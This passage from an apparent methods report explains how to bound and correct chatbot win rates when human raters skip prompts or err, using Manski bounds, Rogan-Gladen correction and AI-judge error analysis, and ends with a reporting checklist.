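An evaluator who can't follow up can still calculate the lowest and highest scores that the missing ratings allow. The economist Charles Manski proposed this approach in 1989. In the example, A has 457.5 wins on the 850 rated prompts. Its win rate would be 45.8 percent if it lost all 150 skipped prompts and 60.8 percent if it won them all. The width of this range, 15 points, equals the share of prompts without a rating.

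*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that the width of the range of possible averages on a rating scale is the share of ratings missing multiplied by the distance between the lowest and highest scores. If 15 percent of ratings are missing on a scale from 1 to 5, a model's average could lie anywhere in a range of 0.6 points. If two models are each missing that share of ratings, the range for the difference between their averages is 1.2 points, which could easily exceed the observed difference.

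These bounds account only for the missing ratings. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) emphasises that sampling error is a separate problem. Adding a sampling margin of about 3 points at each end gives a range from 42.7 to 63.8 percent. Rating more prompts would narrow the margins, but if raters kept skipping 15 percent of them, the 15-point gap between the bounds would remain.

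In the example, the 15-point range accurately describes what the ratings alone can establish about A, but it can't show which chatbot is better. Critics usually object that such ranges are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in 1953 and abandoned them because they were so often very conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that assuming data are missing at random yields a single figure but may greatly reduce credibility.

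Bounds become more useful as coverage rises. Philipp and colleagues left an answer out of a model's score if the physicians reached no majority verdict, which happened for about 2 percent of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's published accuracy is 66.0 percent. Counting its 80 unresolved answers as all wrong or all right gives a range of 64.6 to 66.7 percent. The range for GPT-5 Nano, the next best model, is 55.2 to 57.7 percent, so the missing verdicts can't have changed the order of those two. The ranges for the two weakest models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, overlap slightly.

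An evaluator can narrow the range with assumptions that readers can judge for themselves. For example, if A's win rate on the skipped specialist prompts is within 15 points of its 35 percent on the rated ones, its overall score lies between 48.8 and 53.3 percent. The evaluator can also work out what would change the conclusion. A's overall score would fall below 50 percent if it won fewer than about 28 percent of the skipped prompts. A cardiologist who reads a few of them may have a view on whether that is likely.

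Recording why each rating is missing also helps. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a study of HIV in Malawi. Some test results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved away. The analysis treats those gaps as unrelated to HIV status, which leaves fewer results in doubt and narrows the bounds.

Suppose that 60 of the 150 skips happened because the rating page crashed. If the evaluator assumes that A would have won 35 percent of those, only 90 prompts remain in doubt, and the range shrinks to between 47.9 and 56.9 percent. Skips marked "I ran out of time" shouldn't be treated the same way, because hard prompts take longer. Moving away may also be partly related to illness, so the analyst should state which reasons count as harmless.

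### Correcting for raters' errors

When generalists have rated everything, nothing is missing, and worst-case bounds on missing ratings have no width. The evaluator has to correct the errors instead. If raters are right with probability *q* whichever model is better, and the observed win rate is *p*, the corrected win rate is

(*p* − (1 − *q*)) / (2*q* − 1).

With *p* = 0.47 and *q* = 0.6, this gives 0.07 / 0.2, which recovers the true 35 percent.

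Raters who prefer longer answers have two accuracy rates, one for each model. Let *a* be the chance that they choose A when A is better, and *b* the chance that they choose B when B is better. The correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, becomes

(*p* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

If generalists are right 80 percent of the time when A is better but only 40 percent when B is, a true specialist win rate of 35 percent for A would be measured as 67 percent. The formula recovers the 35 percent. An evaluator who used only the generalists' average accuracy, 54 percent, would get an impossible win rate of about 260 percent. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, as when generalists choose A 60 percent of the time regardless of which model is better, the ratings contain no information about which is better and the formula divides by zero.

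The correction also increases chance variation, because dividing by 2*q* − 1 multiplies the variance by 1/(2*q* − 1)², which is 25 at 60 percent accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability when an AI judge is barely better than chance. The table shows the effect on A's specialist win rate with 200 ratings, assuming the evaluator knows *q* exactly.

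| Generalists' accuracy | Variance multiplied by | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 | 17.6 points |
| 70% | 6.3 | 8.8 points |
| 80% | 2.8 | 5.8 points |
| 90% | 1.6 | 4.3 points |
| 100% | 1 | 3.4 points |

Fifty error-free specialist ratings have a standard error of 6.7 points and are far more informative than 200 corrected ratings from generalists who are right 60 percent of the time. Matching the specialists' precision would take about 1,370 generalist ratings, each on a different prompt. At half an hour per rating, the generalist ratings would cost about $11,000 in wages at $16 an hour, compared with $2,125 for the 50 specialist ratings at $85 an hour.

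Real specialists make errors too. If they are right 82 percent of the time, the rough estimate from GDPval, their 50 ratings have a standard error of about 11 points after correction, which is still better than 18.

Combining the specialists' and generalists' ratings hardly helps. Suppose that error-free specialists rate a random 50 of the 200 prompts and generalists rate all 200. The simplest method takes the generalists' average and adds the average difference, specialist minus generalist, on the 50 prompts both groups rated. Its standard error is about 8.3 points, which is larger than with the specialists' ratings alone. A refinement called PPI++ weights the generalists' ratings to minimize the variance. Here its standard error would be less than 2 percent smaller than with the specialists' ratings alone.

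Nobody knows *q* exactly, so the evaluator has to estimate it from prompts that both groups have rated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes the uncertainty in this estimate. If the evaluator measures the generalists' accuracy on 100 further specialist prompts, of which A should win 35, including this uncertainty raises the standard error of the corrected result from about 18 points to 30. Using the specialists' 100 ratings directly would give a standard error of 4.8 points.

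Lee and colleagues also worked out when correcting an imperfect judge's results is better than using only the human labels needed to measure its errors. They assumed that the judge can rate an unlimited number of prompts for almost nothing. If the judge is equally accurate whichever verdict is right, their condition implies that correction can be better only when accuracy is above about 85 percent. At 90 percent accuracy, correction is better when the true score is between about 17 and 83 percent.

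None of the seven AI judges tested on votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. Even so, the correction removed most of the bias from six models' win rates on Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95 percent intervals for the corrected win rates were 18 to 27 points wide.

The correction also assumes that raters make errors at the same rate on the prompts used to measure their accuracy and on the prompts being scored. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's errors on 164 pairs of items from scientific reviews, then used the error rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The larger set included comparisons between two human reviewers, which the smaller set didn't have. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested."

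When accuracy is low, small departures from that assumption change the corrected win rate a lot. If the evaluator corrects for 60 percent accuracy, A's specialist win rate is calculated as 42.5 percent when the generalists were actually right 55 percent of the time, and 27.5 percent when they were right 65 percent of the time.

### Published skip rates

Few evaluations of AI models seem to publish how often raters skipped, and fewer still break the figure down by field. The study by Yang and colleagues, one of the clearest exceptions, let lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise and lists a skip rate for each task. The rate was between about 8 and 19 percent for most of the transactional tasks, such as drafting deal documents, and between 0 and about 8 percent for most of the litigation tasks.

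The lawyers' backgrounds don't obviously explain the difference, since 71 percent of them reported expertise in litigation and 63 percent in transactions. They may have known less about the particular kinds of deal involved. At these rates, an evaluator who pooled the tasks would give litigation slightly more weight than it had in the original set.

Philipp and colleagues break abstentions down by question difficulty instead of field. Physicians differed in how often they abstained, and on the hardest questions about a quarter of them abstained on more than 41 percent of answers. The benchmark still has a verdict on 98 percent of answers, partly because each answer was assigned to at least two physicians. The missing verdicts were concentrated among the hardest questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the physicians reached no majority on 1 percent of answers to the easiest questions and 7.5 percent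 of answers to the hardest.

The researchers also gave nine AI judges the option to abstain. Seven used it on at most 0.51 percent of answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never used it. Replacing the physicians with either of those two would raise coverage to 100 percent but would not show whether that judge knew enough to rate the answers. Philipp and colleagues recommend assessing a judge's agreement with physicians and its coverage together.

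Other researchers have let raters opt out, but their descriptions of the rating procedure don't include how often raters did so. Jung and colleagues let annotators occasionally skip a comparison if they gave a reason. For *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), raters recruited online could swap a query for another if they didn't know the topic. Swapping is harder to audit than skipping because, if the platform doesn't record the rejected query, the data look complete even though the sample has shifted towards familiar topics.

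No published evaluation found so far breaks down skipped ratings by the model whose answers raters saw. Without that breakdown, readers can't check whether skipping favoured one model.

### What to report

The table below shows the main results for the version of the example in which raters skip 75 percent of the specialist prompts. It assumes that the evaluator has checked the knowledge of everyone who rated a specialist prompt.

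| Prompts | Sampled | Qualified coverage | A's win rate | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 800 | 100% | 55% ± 3.4 | 55% |
| Specialist | 200 | 25% | 35% ± 13 | 8.8% to 83.8% |
| All, raw | 1,000 | 85% | 53.8% ± 3.4 | 45.8% to 60.8% |
| All, reweighted | 1,000 | 85% | 51% ± 3.8 | 45.8% to 60.8% |

A reader can see that A does worse on specialist prompts, that three-quarters of those prompts have no rating, and that the overall result doesn't settle which chatbot is better. A full report should also cover the following:

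1. Give the number of prompts sampled, rated, skipped and flagged in each field, with the raters' reasons.
2. Break skips and flags down by model. For side-by-side comparisons, break them down by pair of models and state whether raters saw the answers before deciding.
3. Report qualified coverage for each field, how the project checked raters' knowledge, and how many qualified people rated each prompt.
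4. State what the analysis did with flagged ratings, ties and swapped prompts.
5. Give the win rate and margin of error for each field. If a field has too few ratings to support a result, say so and combine it with related fields.
6. Publish the raw and reweighted overall scores, along with the weights.
7. If the analysis corrects for rater error, give the error rates for each model, the number and type of prompts used to measure them, and an interval that includes the uncertainty in those rates.
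8. Give the worst-case range for the overall score, and the win rate on the unrated prompts at which the leading model would change.
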